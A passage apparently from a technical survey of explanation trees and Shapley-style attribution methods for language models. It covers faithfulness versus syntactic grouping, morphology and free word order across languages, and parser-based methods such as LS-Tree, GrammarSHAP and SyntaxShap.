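The syntactic grouping of this review is ((not cheap) (but good)). *Cheap* has no effect on the classifier's output, and the two words that affect it are in different phrases. A tree with these groups would still get a perfect F1 score, even though it wrongly suggests that the classifier applied *not* to *cheap*.

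| Group | Probability of "negative" without the group | Probability with only the group |
|---|---|---|
| *not cheap* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *not* … *good* | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A deletion test ranks the wrong group higher, since removing *not cheap* changes the probability by 0.8 and removing *not* and *good* changes it by only 0.4. A test that keeps only the group's words identifies the right one, because *not* and *good* alone reproduce the full output. A faithful explanation of this classifier must group these two distant words, but no constituent of the sentence contains only them.

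In the phrase *not a bad film*, a faithful group of words is not a constituent. The hypothetical sentiment model in the first example gives *not bad* a probability of 0.85, almost as high as for the whole phrase. But the phrase has the structure (not (a (bad film))), so no constituent contains *not* and *bad* without *film*. The constituent *bad film* gets only 0.10, so showing it alone would suggest the opposite prediction.

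HEDGE found a similar pattern in a real model. BERT correctly rated a review containing *not a bad* as positive, and HEDGE split off those three words in its first step. An LSTM missed the connection between *not* and *bad* and rated the review negative. *Not a bad* is not a constituent because it stops before the noun, so it would count as an error when compared with a treebank, even though it explains why the two models disagreed.

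Readable units help to locate important text even if the model does not use those units, but they are less reliable for explaining how the words combine. A person who wants to know which part of a long article affected a summary may be satisfied with a sentence or a noun phrase, and MExGen's scores for such units measure real changes in the output. In the example *not cheap but good*, a score of 0.8 for *not cheap* is accurate, since removing the phrase changes the probability by that much. But a reader would probably conclude that the classifier disliked the price.

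Another reply is that researchers need not choose between grammar and faithfulness, because they can score the two separately. A tree could have a high F1 and a weak result on insertion tests, or the reverse, and both numbers would be informative. This works only if the faithfulness test depends on the tree, and the AOPC figures for HEDGE and PE do not depend on it. Ju and colleagues' experiment is a better model because it keeps the attribution scores fixed and changes only the groups, so any difference in the result comes from the tree. Adding a treebank's tree to that comparison would show how much less faithful a grammatical tree is, if at all.

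## Languages with rich morphology and free word order

Researchers have tested explanation trees almost entirely on English, where the words of a phrase usually stand together and a word is often a single token. Many other languages differ in one or both respects. Latin and Czech use word endings to show who does what, so their word order is freer. Turkish and Finnish express in one word what English expresses in several.

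No published study appears to have built explanation trees for a classifier in a language with rich morphology and free word order and scored them against a treebank. Conclusions about how well the trees would perform are therefore inferences from related experiments on trees built from a model's internal signals, the faithfulness of word scores, and how models use word endings and word order.

### Separated words and crossing links

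In the Latin phrase *magna cum laude* ("with great praise"), *magna* ("great") describes *laude* ("praise"), but the preposition *cum* ("with") stands between them. A method that joins only adjacent words can return [magna [cum laude]] or [[magna cum] laude], but not a tree that groups *magna* and *laude* without *cum*.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the grammar behind the reference tree:

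- In a constituent analysis, *magna laude* is a noun phrase inside a prepositional phrase, and both contiguous trees miss it.
- Universal Dependencies makes *laude* the head of both other words. The tree is then projective, because the only word between *magna* and *laude* also depends on *laude*.
- An annotation that makes prepositions the heads of their phrases has *laude* depend on *cum* and *magna* depend on *laude*. The link between *magna* and *laude* passes over *cum*, so it crosses the link from *cum* to its own head elsewhere in the sentence.

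Some sentences have crossing links because other words split a phrase. The Prague Dependency Treebank of Czech contains the sentence *Z nich je jen jedna na kvalitu* ("Only one of them concerns quality"), word for word "of them is only one for quality". The verb *je* ("is") is the root, and *jedna* ("one") and *na* ("for") depend on it. *Z nich* ("of them") belongs to *jedna*, so the link from *jedna* to *z* crosses the link from *je* to *na*. Any contiguous span that contains *z nich* and *jedna* also contains *je*. A projective tree has no crossing links, so it can include at most five of the sentence's six links.

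Such crossings are rare in most treebanks. *Are crossing dependencies really scarce?* (2017) compares the number of crossings in real trees with the number expected if the same words were linked at random. On average, real trees have 5.6% of the expected crossings in Dutch, 3.9% in Bengali, 1.8% in Czech, 1.0% in Basque and about 0.1% in Arabic and Catalan. Dutch has more crossings than Czech, although Czech word order is freer, so free word order and crossing links are separate problems. The percentages understate how many sentences a projective method gets wrong, because a single crossing rules out the correct tree.

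Free word order can split a constituent even when no dependency links cross. The Latin sentence *puella agricolam amat* ("the girl loves the farmer") can appear in all six orders of its three words. In two of them, such as *agricolam puella amat*, the subject separates the verb from its object, so no contiguous span contains just the verb phrase. The dependency tree is the same in all six, with *puella* and *agricolam* both depending on *amat*. *Building Tamil Treebanks* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer dependencies for Tamil, whose word order is also flexible.

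*An Annotation Scheme for Free Word Order Languages* lists many ways constituents split, including topicalisation (moving a phrase to the front), extraposition (moving part of a phrase to the end, as in the JetBlue sentence from the first section) and split noun phrases. It also argues that theories of constituent structure for these languages differ strongly. An F1 score against a constituent treebank therefore measures agreement with one theory's choices to a greater extent than it does in English.

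### Grammar inside words

The Turkish word *kitaplarımızda* means "in our books". *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) divides it into four morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word: *kitap* ("book"), *lar* (plural), *ımız* ("our") and *da* ("in"). A tree over words would show how the three English words combine, but would show the Turkish word as a single leaf.

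A tree over subword tokens could show more, but a tokenizer chooses its pieces by frequency rather than grammar. Altinok measures how well tokens match morphemes by comparing where each ends. If a tokenizer splits *kitaplarımızda* into *ki*, *tap*, *lar*, *ımız* and *da*, four of its five endings are correct and it finds all four morpheme endings, for an F1 of 0.89. But an attribution score for *ki*, which is only part of the stem *kitap*, still has no grammatical interpretation.

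Tokenizers often split inflected words into several tokens. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) counted tokens in 42 languages for multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), two masked models that each cover about 100 languages. The inflected words they studied had 3.1 tokens on average in multilingual BERT and 2.6 in XLM-R. Leaving out sentences with split words, as Jumelet and Zuidema did for English, would leave very little text in many of these languages.

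To get a tree over words, a method must therefore pool token scores into word scores, and the pooling rule can change the tree. Suppose *kitaplarımızda* is followed by *okuduk* ("we read"), which splits into *oku*, *du* and *k*. The two words have 4 × 3 = 12 token pairs. If *da* and *oku* have an interaction score of 0.6 and the other pairs score 0, adding the scores or taking the highest gives the word pair 0.6, but averaging gives it only 0.05. Two unsplit words with a score of 0.2 would rank below this pair under adding or taking the highest, and above it under averaging. Averaging thus penalises long words, and adding can favour them if many small scores have the same sign.

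Removing all of a word's tokens at once avoids the problem. Wu and colleagues do this in Perturbed Masking, as do Hoover and colleagues, who calculate a split word's probability by multiplying the probability of its first token by that of the second given the first, and so on. The number of mask tokens seems to matter little. In early experiments, Acs and colleagues found almost no difference between replacing each word with a single mask and masking every piece. But removing whole words ignores the structure inside them, so it cannot show that *da* is the part of *kitaplarımızda* that relates the word to the verb.

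When a word is split into several tokens, methods that use hidden vectors have to choose which token will represent it. Acs and colleagues compared the first and last tokens and found that the last was better for identifying grammatical features in 98% of their tests, probably because grammatical endings come at the end of the word. A tree built from first-token vectors could miss the part of the word that marks its grammatical features.

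### Removing a word that agrees with others

Many languages repeat grammatical information across words. In the Spanish phrase *las casas blancas* ("the white houses"), the article, noun and adjective are all feminine plural. Removing *casas* leaves two words that still show its gender and number. Replacing it with a masculine noun such as *pisos* ("flats") makes the phrase ungrammatical, so a change in the model's output may reflect the broken agreement as well as the loss of *casas*.

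An ideal model of gender agreement in *las casas blancas* outputs 1 if all three words have the same gender and 0 otherwise. If each removed word is replaced with a masculine one, the output is 1 only when all three words are original or all three are replacements. For any pair, the difference d is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the third word is original and 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 when it is a replacement, so all three pairs have a Shapley interaction index of 1. Grammar links *casas* to each of the other two words but does not link *las* to *blancas*, and the scores do not reflect this difference.

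Agreement can thus help a method find a group of words while hiding the syntactic links between those words. The calculation also assumes that the model reacts only to agreement. In a sentiment classifier, broken agreement is more likely to add noise.

Filling the gap with a word that fits the rest of the sentence has the opposite problem. The words *las* and *blancas* make another feminine plural noun likely, so the grammatical information survives the removal. Acs and colleagues measured how much survives by training a small classifier to read a grammatical feature, such as case or gender, from XLM-R's vector for a word. The classifier was 91.8% accurate on ordinary sentences and 80.0% accurate when they masked the word itself, though some of these correct answers come from guessing the most common value.

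### Trees scored against treebanks

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Hoover and colleagues, who built dependency trees from mutual information, a score based on hiding words. They used a multilingual BERT and the same 1,000 sentences in each of 20 languages. The table gives UUAS in per cent for seven of these languages. The standard trees use signed scores and have no crossing links, and each of the last two columns changes one of these settings.

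| Language | Linking neighbours | BERT's trees | Ignoring the sign of scores | Allowing crossing links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42 | 43 | 45 | 41 |
| German | 42 | 46 | 48 | 44 |
| Czech | 48 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| Finnish | 52 | 47 | 48 | 45 |
| Icelandic | 49 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| Hindi | 51 | 41 | 42 | 38 |
| Arabic | 58 | 45 | 51 | 43 |

BERT's trees also score lower than trees that link each word to its neighbour in Turkish (48% against 55%) and Korean (49% against 58%). BERT's trees score about as high in Finnish as in English, so the results in Finnish, Turkish and Korean look poor mainly because the neighbour-linking trees score higher than they do in English. Neighbouring words are grammatically linked more often in these three languages than in English.

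The results do not vary consistently with morphological richness. German and Czech have more endings than English, yet in both languages BERT's trees do at least as well as linking adjacent words. Three quarters of the sentences were translated from English and may have kept some English word order, so free word order could be a bigger problem in ordinary text than these results suggest.

Constituent trees give a more favourable picture. Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, extended the attention method of Kim, Choi and colleagues, which cuts a sentence where the attention weights of two neighbouring words differ most. Their method judges whole spans instead:

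1. Score each span by the average distance between its words' attention weights. In one version this is the average over all pairs of words, and in the other each word's distance from the span's average weights.
2. Use dynamic programming, which reuses the results for short spans to handle longer ones, to find the tree with the lowest total cost.
3. Repeat this for the 20 attention heads that do best on a validation set with reference trees, and combine the resulting trees.

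The next table gives F1 for the second version with XLM-R. For the English heads column, Kim, Li and Lee chose the heads using only English trees, so the method used no annotation from the other eight languages. For the unsupervised grammars, the table shows the better of two neural parsers trained on unannotated text.

| Language | Heads chosen for each language | Heads chosen for English | Unsupervised grammar | Random trees |
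|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.0 | 47.0 | 55.7 | 18.1 |
| Basque | 45.1 | 43.7 | 30.2 | – |
| French | 45.5 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 16.2 |
| German | 41.6 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 13.9 |
| Hebrew | 45.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 | – |
| Hungarian | 43.4 | 41.9 | 38.3 | – |
| Korean | 54.3 | 48.9 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Polish | 44.6 | 44.8 | 32.4 | – |
| Swedish | 41.5 | 41.4 | 23.7 | 16.4 |

The English figure for random trees comes from the earlier study by Kim, Choi and colleagues. Right-branching trees score 26.4% in French, 14.7% in German and 19.2% in Korean, so the method beats them by 19 to 35 points, compared with about 8 in English. Kim, Li and Lee left such trees out of their nine-language comparison because they considered the unsupervised grammars stronger baselines, but one of the two grammars scored 14.5% in Swedish, below random trees. Yamaki and colleagues report 34.2% for right-branching trees in Polish,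 so the method's lead there would be only about 10 points if the test sentences are comparable.

Choosing heads on English trees lowers the score only slightly, except in Korean, where it falls by 5.4 points. This is encouraging for languages without a treebank, although all nine languages are better represented in XLM-R's training data than most of the world's languages.

Korean is also the clearest case where the result depends on the formalism. With multilingual BERT, this method reaches an F1 of 49.8%, more than twice the score of any of the three comparison trees. Hoover and colleagues' dependency trees, also from a multilingual BERT, score 9 points below the comparison tree. The two studies used different metrics and treebanks, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the formalism. But taken separately, the two results would suggest confident and opposite answers about Korean.

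Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, score spans by changing the input, which is closer to how explanation methods work. They replace each span with a single mask, mask everything around it, and move it to the start and the end of the sentence. Each time, they measure how much the model's vectors change. They assume that a constituent is fairly independent of its surroundings, so they look for the tree whose spans cause the least change. With BERT, the method reaches an F1 of 49.0% in English, compared with 42.1% for Perturbed Masking, and it beats earlier methods in six of the eight other languages that Kim, Li and Lee tested.

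Both methods score contiguous spans against contiguous reference groups, so their results don't show how well they recover constituents whose words are separated. Moving a span may also be a weaker test where word order is free, because parts of a phrase can often move on their own.

Comparison trees also need checking in each language. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) gives a Japanese example where the tree built from BERT's attention is a left-branching chain, which is a strong comparison tree for Japanese.

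### Where models find grammatical information

Acs and colleagues used Shapley values to find which words in a sentence help a model identify a grammatical feature. They created 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as identifying the case of a Hungarian noun from 18 options. The players were nine positions: the target word, each of the three words on either side, everything further left and everything further right. The value of a set of positions was a small classifier's accuracy with all other positions masked, scaled so that masking everything gives 0 and masking nothing gives 100. Testing every set takes 2⁹ = 512 experiments per task.

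With XLM-R, the word itself contributed 54% on average, the words before it 27% and the words after it 19%. Words more than three positions away contributed 11% in total. The words before contributed more than the words after in 172 of the 247 tasks. Models with random weights showed no such difference, so it doesn't come from the network's design. About four fifths of the languages are European, which may explain part of the pattern.

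The results differ widely between languages, which the averages do not show. In identifying the grammatical case of Hindi proper nouns, the next word contributed more than 70% and the noun itself −12%, so the classifier did better without seeing the noun. This is because Hindi marks a noun's role with small words placed after it. For Arabic and Irish nouns, and for German nouns with their articles, the preceding word was more informative than the noun. In the Uralic languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, masking the neighbouring words hardly affected the identification of case, because the ending is enough.

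This suggests that in explanation trees, the same grammatical relation may appear as an interaction between words in one language but not in another. If the case of a Finnish noun is clear from its ending, hiding the surrounding words changes little, so a method that looks only for joint effects between words could miss a relation the model represents well. Nobody appears to have tested this. The experiment also measured what a trained classifier can extract from the model, not what the model uses to make predictions.

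In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested the models' own predictions. They masked one content word per sentence, changed the rest of the sentence in one of four ways, and counted how often the model recovered the masked word exactly. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy in per cent.

| Language | Original | Every word in its dictionary form | Content words shuffled | Heads swapped with a dependent | All words shuffled |
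|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 21.8 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| German | 33.8 | 15.0 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

Shuffling the words hurt the predictions as much in Russian as in English, and so did swapping heads with their dependents, even though Russian marks the roles of nouns with case endings, which might make a model less dependent on word order. Multilingual models thus seem to rely strongly on position in Russian, and interaction scores may well fall with distance there too.

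However, random shuffling is harsher than free word order because it produces sentences that no Russian speaker would say. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their test mixes the two effects. Shuffling also reduced accuracy much less in the experiments of Acs and colleagues, who left the word under study visible and in place and trained the classifier on shuffled sentences. Accuracy for XLM-R fell only from 91.8% to 86.1%.

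Feldman and colleagues could conclude little about Turkish. Many Turkish words had more than the six tokens the test allowed, and the models recovered so few of the remaining words that a drop in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

### Faithfulness of word scores in six languages

Some tree-building methods, such as that of Ju and colleagues, start from existing attribution scores. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how faithful such scores are in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, using sentiment classification and seven autoregressive models. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

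retention = [ s(kept tokens) − s(empty input) ] / [ s(full input) − s(empty input) ]

Here s is the model's score for its prediction. In one of their examples, the full review scores 0.78, the kept tokens 0.72 and an empty input 0.50, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. They then computed retention for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and 50% means it does no better than chance.

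Win rates for attention scores ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%, both in German. The highest came from Qwen 2.5 when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens, and the lowest from DeepSeek when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. DeepSeek's rate was 31 points higher, at 43.2%, when they deleted the tokens instead. In Turkish, deletion gave rates from 29.7% for GPT-2 to 79.3% for Qwen.

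Heavier token splitting might make the scores less faithful, because it spreads a word's importance over many pieces. The table compares token splitting and faithfulness for deletion. The token columns show the number of tokens per character, relative to English.

| Language | GPT-2, tokens | GPT-2, win rate (%) | Llama 3.1, tokens | Llama 3.1, win rate (%) | Mistral, tokens | Mistral, win rate (%) |
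|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.8× | 15.8 | 1.3× | 80.8 | 1.4× | 53.5 |
| German | 2.0× | 49.1 | 1.4× | 39.1 | 1.5× | 65.6 |
| Hindi | 8.1× | 65.4 | 2.5× | 44.6 | 5.0× | 53.1 |
| Chinese | 10.7× | 57.5 | 4.2× | 49.1 | 5.7× | 60.2 |

GPT-2 did worst in French, whose words it splits least, and best in Hindi. Llama 3.1 did far better in French than in German, although it splits words almost equally in both. Token splitting may matter, but it alone does not explain the differences between languages.

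Because each language's dataset is different, Basu and Chakraborty also translated the same English reviews into French and German. With the translated reviews, GPT-2's win rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6% in French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% in German. A ranking of languages by faithfulness would therefore partly reflect differences between the datasets.

These tests cover flat lists of attention and gradient scores, not trees or interaction scores, but they suggest that if trees built from attention scores are faithful in one language, we cannot assume they are faithful in another, or even for another model in the same language.

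### Possible repairs

An explanation tree could have morphemes as its leaves, so that *da* in *kitaplarımızda* gets its own interaction with the verb. This requires a program that splits words into morphemes, and the model's tokens must end where the morphemes do. The model could be retrained with a tokenizer that splits words at morpheme boundaries, but the explanation would then be of a different model.

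The known results measure the accuracy of models, not of explanations. According to Altinok's review of earlier work, a Turkish tokenizer that keeps endings whole brought small but consistent gains, while in another study a morpheme-based tokenizer did slightly worse than standard ones. Altinok's own character-level network identified Turkish grammatical features with 96% accuracy but found the right head for only 65% of words, compared with 82% for a parser based on a Turkish BERT. Access to the endings is evidently not enough to recover the links between words.

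A simpler option that works with existing models is to replace a word with its dictionary form instead of removing it, which isolates the effect of the ending. Feldman and colleagues' second column suggests that this would pick up a real effect in German, Spanish and Russian and almost none in Chinese. But they changed every word at once, and nobody seems to have used dictionary forms as replacement inputs for attribution scores.

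Jian and Reddy replace a word with others of the same part of speech. In Spanish or Russian, the replacement would also have to match in gender, number and case to preserve agreement. A tagger could check this, but it would require more annotated data. Replacing agreeing words together would show whether the model tracks agreement, much as swapping both halves of a bracket pair revealed the bracket rule. It would not show which word is the head in a phrase such as *las casas blancas*.

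Ju and colleagues' method can already group separated words, such as *magna* and *laude*, but they tested it only on English and only for faithfulness. Such groups can be scored against a treebank by comparing sets of words instead of start and end positions. In the Czech sentence, for example, the reference group for *jedna* would be *jedna* and all the words that depend on it, directly or indirectly. However, allowing separated words makes many more trees possible, so noisy scores are more likely to produce a wrong group.

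**Trees with crossing links.** The maximum spanning tree algorithms described earlier can return crossing links without any change to the scores. In Hoover and colleagues' results, allowing crossings lowered UUAS by 1 to 3 points in all seven languages in the table, including Czech. Crossings are rare in real trees, so most of those an algorithm adds probably come from errors in the scores. A compromise would be to penalize each crossing, with the penalty set to match how often the language has them. But setting the penalty would require a treebank, and there is no evidence yet that interaction scores are accurate enough to pick out the right crossings.

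## Taking the structure from a parser

Parser-free methods have to build a tree from noisy scores. A parser supplies the tree before the language model runs, so the model's outputs only determine the scores on it. Methods that use a parser differ in how much of the calculation the tree controls. In most, the tree limits which combinations of words the model receives.

### The Owen value

The Shapley value averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could join the input. The Owen value, which dates from 1977, averages only over the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively, according to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022).

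Suppose a parser groups *not very good* as [not [very good]]. Two of the six orders insert *not* between *very* and *good*, so four remain. With the hypothetical sentiment model from the earlier sections, *good* adds 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 in these four orders. Its Owen value is the average, 0.425, compared with a Shapley value of 0.383. The general formula, as printed in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025), is

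Owen(i) = Σ_R Σ_T [1 / (m × b)] × [1 / C(m − 1, |R|)] × [1 / C(b − 1, |T|)] × [ v(Q + T + i) − v(Q + T) ]

Here m is the number of groups and b is the number of words in word i's group. R runs over all sets of the other groups, Q contains every word in the groups in R, and T runs over all sets of the other words in i's group. Only i's group can therefore be partly present. For *good*, both m and b are 2, so all four differences have a weight of 1/4.

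The values still add up to the model's output. The Owen value equals the Shapley value if every word is its own group or all words form one group.

Grouping saves model runs because it skips many combinations. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives an example with six players in groups of two, three and one. Scoring a player in the group of two takes eight differences, compared with 32 for the Shapley value. For a 20-word sentence made of five four-word phrases, the Owen value needs 1,152 model runs instead of 1,048,576.

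A parse tree has more than one level of groups, and the same rule can apply at every level. According to *Exact explainer*, a page in the SHAP software library's documentation, exact scores for M inputs then take on the order of M² model runs if the tree is balanced, compared with 2^M for Shapley values. A word in a balanced tree sits about log₂ M levels deep, and at each level the neighbouring group is either included or left out, so each of the M words has about 2^(log₂ M) = M contexts.

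English parse trees are often far from balanced. In [I [prefer [a [morning flight]]]], the word *flight* is four levels deep and has 2⁴ = 16 contexts, which is every combination of the other four words. Computing exact scores for this tree takes as many model runs as it would without a parser, and the same is true of long right-branching sentences. In practice, the reduction in model runs comes from using only one or two levels of the tree, or from stopping early.

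### A fixed tree without a parser

PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, works recursively through a binary tree of tokens and stops early. The tree comes from a clustering procedure, not a parser. The SHAP documentation calls the results Owen values, but a contributor on GitHub objected that, because the groups are nested, they are strictly Winter values, the game theory term for the version with several levels.

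With a limited number of model runs, PartitionSHAP often leaves credit on a group without dividing it among the words. SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook describes this as acceptable for text, where a run of neighbouring words is a sensible unit, but less so for tables of data. If the method stopped at *very good* in the running example, the pair would score 0.45, or 0.225 per word if split evenly. Splitting the pair with further model runs gives 0.025 for *very* and 0.425 for *good*.

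PartitionSHAP is a useful comparison for parser-based methods because it restricts the word groups in a similar way but uses no grammatical knowledge. A parser is worth using only if its groups do better than PartitionSHAP's.

### Scores on constituents

*LS-Tree* uses the parse tree to choose the model's inputs. It runs the model once on the words under each node, then looks for the word scores ψ that come closest to reproducing all these outputs by simple addition:

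minimise Σ_S [ v(S) − Σ ψ(i) ]²

The outer sum is over the nodes S of the parse tree, and the inner sum is over the words i in S. For [not [very good]], the five nodes have outputs of −0.2 for *not*, 0 for *very*, 0.6 for *good*, 0.9 for *very good* and −0.2 for the whole phrase. The best-fitting word scores are −0.5, 0 and 0.6, which add up to 0.1 instead of −0.2 because three scores cannot fit all five outputs exactly.

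The method then measures interaction as the change in these word scores when a node enters the calculation. To score *very good*, it first leaves out that node and everything above it, which gives *very* a score of 0 and *good* a score of 0.6. Adding the node back raises them to 0.1 and 0.7, so the signed interaction score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The same calculation for the whole phrase gives −0.5. These scores fit the example well, since *very* reinforces *good* and *not* reverses the result.

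If each split has two branches, a sentence of n words has 2n − 1 nodes, so 20 words take only 39 model runs. The paper presents its scores as an extension of the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words with equal weight. The proof relies on the Banzhaf value being the best additive approximation of a model when every combination is available. This holds if the approximation includes a constant term, but the printed formula has none. For the eight outputs in the running example, the formula without a constant gives −0.45, 0.10 and 0.50, while the Banzhaf values are −0.525, 0.025 and 0.425. The scores are still a reasonable fit to the nodes, but their link to game theory is weaker than the theorem implies.

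The paper used LS-Tree scores to compare sentiment models with a linear model that only adds up word weights. On film reviews from SST, the average correlation with the linear weights was 0.59 for a convolutional network, 0.58 for an LSTM and 0.47 for BERT, so BERT's predictions depended the most of the three on how words combine. In one review, BERT's strongest interaction joined *funny* with *but perilously slight*, a contrast that a linear model cannot represent.

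*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) keeps the SHAP framework but uses constituents as its units. A constituency parser divides the sentence at every level of its tree, from single words up to the whole sentence. At each level, KernelSHAP treats each constituent as one feature and removes it as a whole.

This differs from adding up the scores of single words. The Shapley values of *very* and *good* add up to 0.37, but the phrase as a unit has a value of 0.45, because calculating the phrase's value doesn't involve running the model on *very not* or *not good*.

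KernelSHAP normally replaces the tokens it removes with tokens from a background set of other texts. Mosca and colleagues used mask tokens instead, which made the explainer about 60 times faster and stopped it from giving high scores to a special token that separates sentences. On 20 reviews, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds per explanation, compared with 2 seconds for PartitionSHAP and almost an hour for word-level KernelSHAP with the scores added up along the parse tree. The evidence for the quality of GrammarSHAP's explanations is weak because Mosca and colleagues ran no quantitative test. They only showed examples in which it found both positive and negative phrases in a mixed review, where the other two methods missed some.

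### SyntaxShap and the levels of a dependency tree

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to explain which words led an autoregressive model to its next word. Each word's level is set by its distance from the root, with the root at level 1, its dependents at level 2, and so on. The method allows a group of words only if it contains every word above some level, any selection of words at that level, and no words below it.

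The score of a word is the plain average of its effect on the allowed groups it can join:

score(i) = (1 / N) Σ_S [ v(S + i) − v(S) ]

N is the number of these groups, which can come from the word's own level or any level above it. In *I prefer a morning flight*, *prefer* is the root, *I* and *flight* are at level 2, and *a* and *morning* are at level 3.

| Word | Groups it can join | N |
|---|---|---|
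| prefer | the empty input | 1 |
| I | the empty input; *prefer*; *prefer … flight* | 3 |
| flight | the empty input; *prefer*; *I prefer* | 3 |
| a | the empty input; *prefer*; *I prefer*; *prefer … flight*; *I prefer … flight*; *I prefer … morning flight* | 6 |
| morning | the empty input; *prefer*; *I prefer*; *prefer … flight*; *I prefer … flight*; *I prefer a flight* | 6 |

The method needs 19 differences, compared with 80 for Shapley values. It measures the effect of *prefer* only by adding it to an empty input, never in a sentence. It adds *morning* to an empty input but never to *flight* alone, so the model never receives the constituent *morning flight* without the verb.

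The formula uses only each word's level, not which head the word depends on. If the parser had wrongly attached *a* and *morning* to *I* instead of *flight*, every score would be the same.

The scores also no longer add up to the model's output. In *not very good*, with *good* as the root and the other two words at level 2, SyntaxShap gives −0.63 for *not*, 0.03 for *very* and 0.6 for *good*, which add up to 0, not −0.2. This happens because SyntaxShap restricts the groups. Amara and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinearity of language models, but Shapley values add up correctly for any model, including nonlinear ones. A second version, SyntaxShap-W, divides each word's score by its level, on the assumption that words near the root matter more.

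### How SyntaxShap compares with other methods

Amara and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using sentences of 5 to 15 tokens from three English datasets. Generics contains general statements, ROCStories contains sentences from everyday stories, and Negation contains short pairs with and without a negation. They kept the highest-scoring half of the words and compared the model's probabilities for its ten most likely next words before and after removing the rest. The table shows the total difference, so lower numbers are better.

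| Method | Mistral, Negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
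| PartitionSHAP | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

On Mistral, one of the two SyntaxShap versions comes first on every dataset. On GPT-2, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values, neither of which uses a parser, beat both versions on all three datasets. SyntaxShap's error there is 36% higher than leave-one-out's on Generics and 41% higher on ROCStories, although Amara and colleagues describe it as slightly behind.

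The Mistral results are hard to interpret because leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores on all three datasets. Two methods that work well on GPT-2 should not do worse than random scores on a stronger model, so there may be a problem with either the test or the way the methods were adapted to Mistral. SyntaxShap's lead over random scores is also small on Mistral, at 0.045 to 0.075 for the unweighted version, compared with more than 0.2 on GPT-2.

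SyntaxShap beat PartitionSHAP in all six comparisons. Amara and colleagues consider PartitionSHAP an implementation of HEDGE, so they conclude that syntactic groups are more faithful than groups chosen to preserve the strongest word interactions. But by their own description, PartitionSHAP follows a word clustering computed in advance, whereas HEDGE measures the model's interactions before each cut. The result therefore doesn't show that a parser's groups are better than groups built from interaction scores.

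Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 inputs in which Mistral ignored a negation, as in *A father is not a father*. In more than 80% of them, SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word. They take this as a sign that faithful explanations need not match human expectations. The scores could also be wrong, and 22 cases without a known correct answer cannot show which explanation is right.

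### Groups of tokens in a medical model

A newer use of parsers is to handle tokens that mean nothing by themselves. BiomedCLIP is a model that rates how well a medical image matches a caption. Its tokenizer splits *saddle embolus*, a kind of blood clot, into *sad*, *dle*, *embol* and *us*, so a score for each token is of little use to a doctor.

*Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) groups the caption's tokens with spaCy's dependency parser. The preferred strategy joins heads with their modifiers. The method then hides or shows each group as a unit and uses up to 50,000 masked versions of the input to fit a formula. The formula has one term for each group or image patch and one for each pair of these.

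On captions of fewer than ten words, the grouped explanations scored slightly higher than single tokens on a combined insertion and deletion test (0.79 compared with 0.73). If the printed margins are standard deviations (0.41 and 0.34), the variation between captions was much larger than this gap. On captions of more than 30 words, single tokens scored slightly higher. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that tokens track the model's scattered attention to background noise, which the groups leave out. But if the model does respond to that noise, a faithful explanation should include it.

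Grouping had a clearer advantage on long captions in adjusted R², which measures how well the fitted formula reproduces the model's outputs, with a penalty for each extra term. Part of this gain is automatic, because grouping leaves fewer than 15 text units and so reduces the penalty. Without the penalty, the strategies fitted about equally well. The parser also made mistakes that affected the explanation. In one caption it separated *breast* from *nodule*, so the method could not test them as a unit.

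### When the parser's tree is not the model's

The main objection to all these methods is that a parser imposes groups the language model may not use. Their defenders can reply that the scores still come from the model, since each score measures a change in the model's output. Applying two different trees to the same model shows to what extent this reply is right.

| Method | Tree | *not* | *very* | *good* | Sum |
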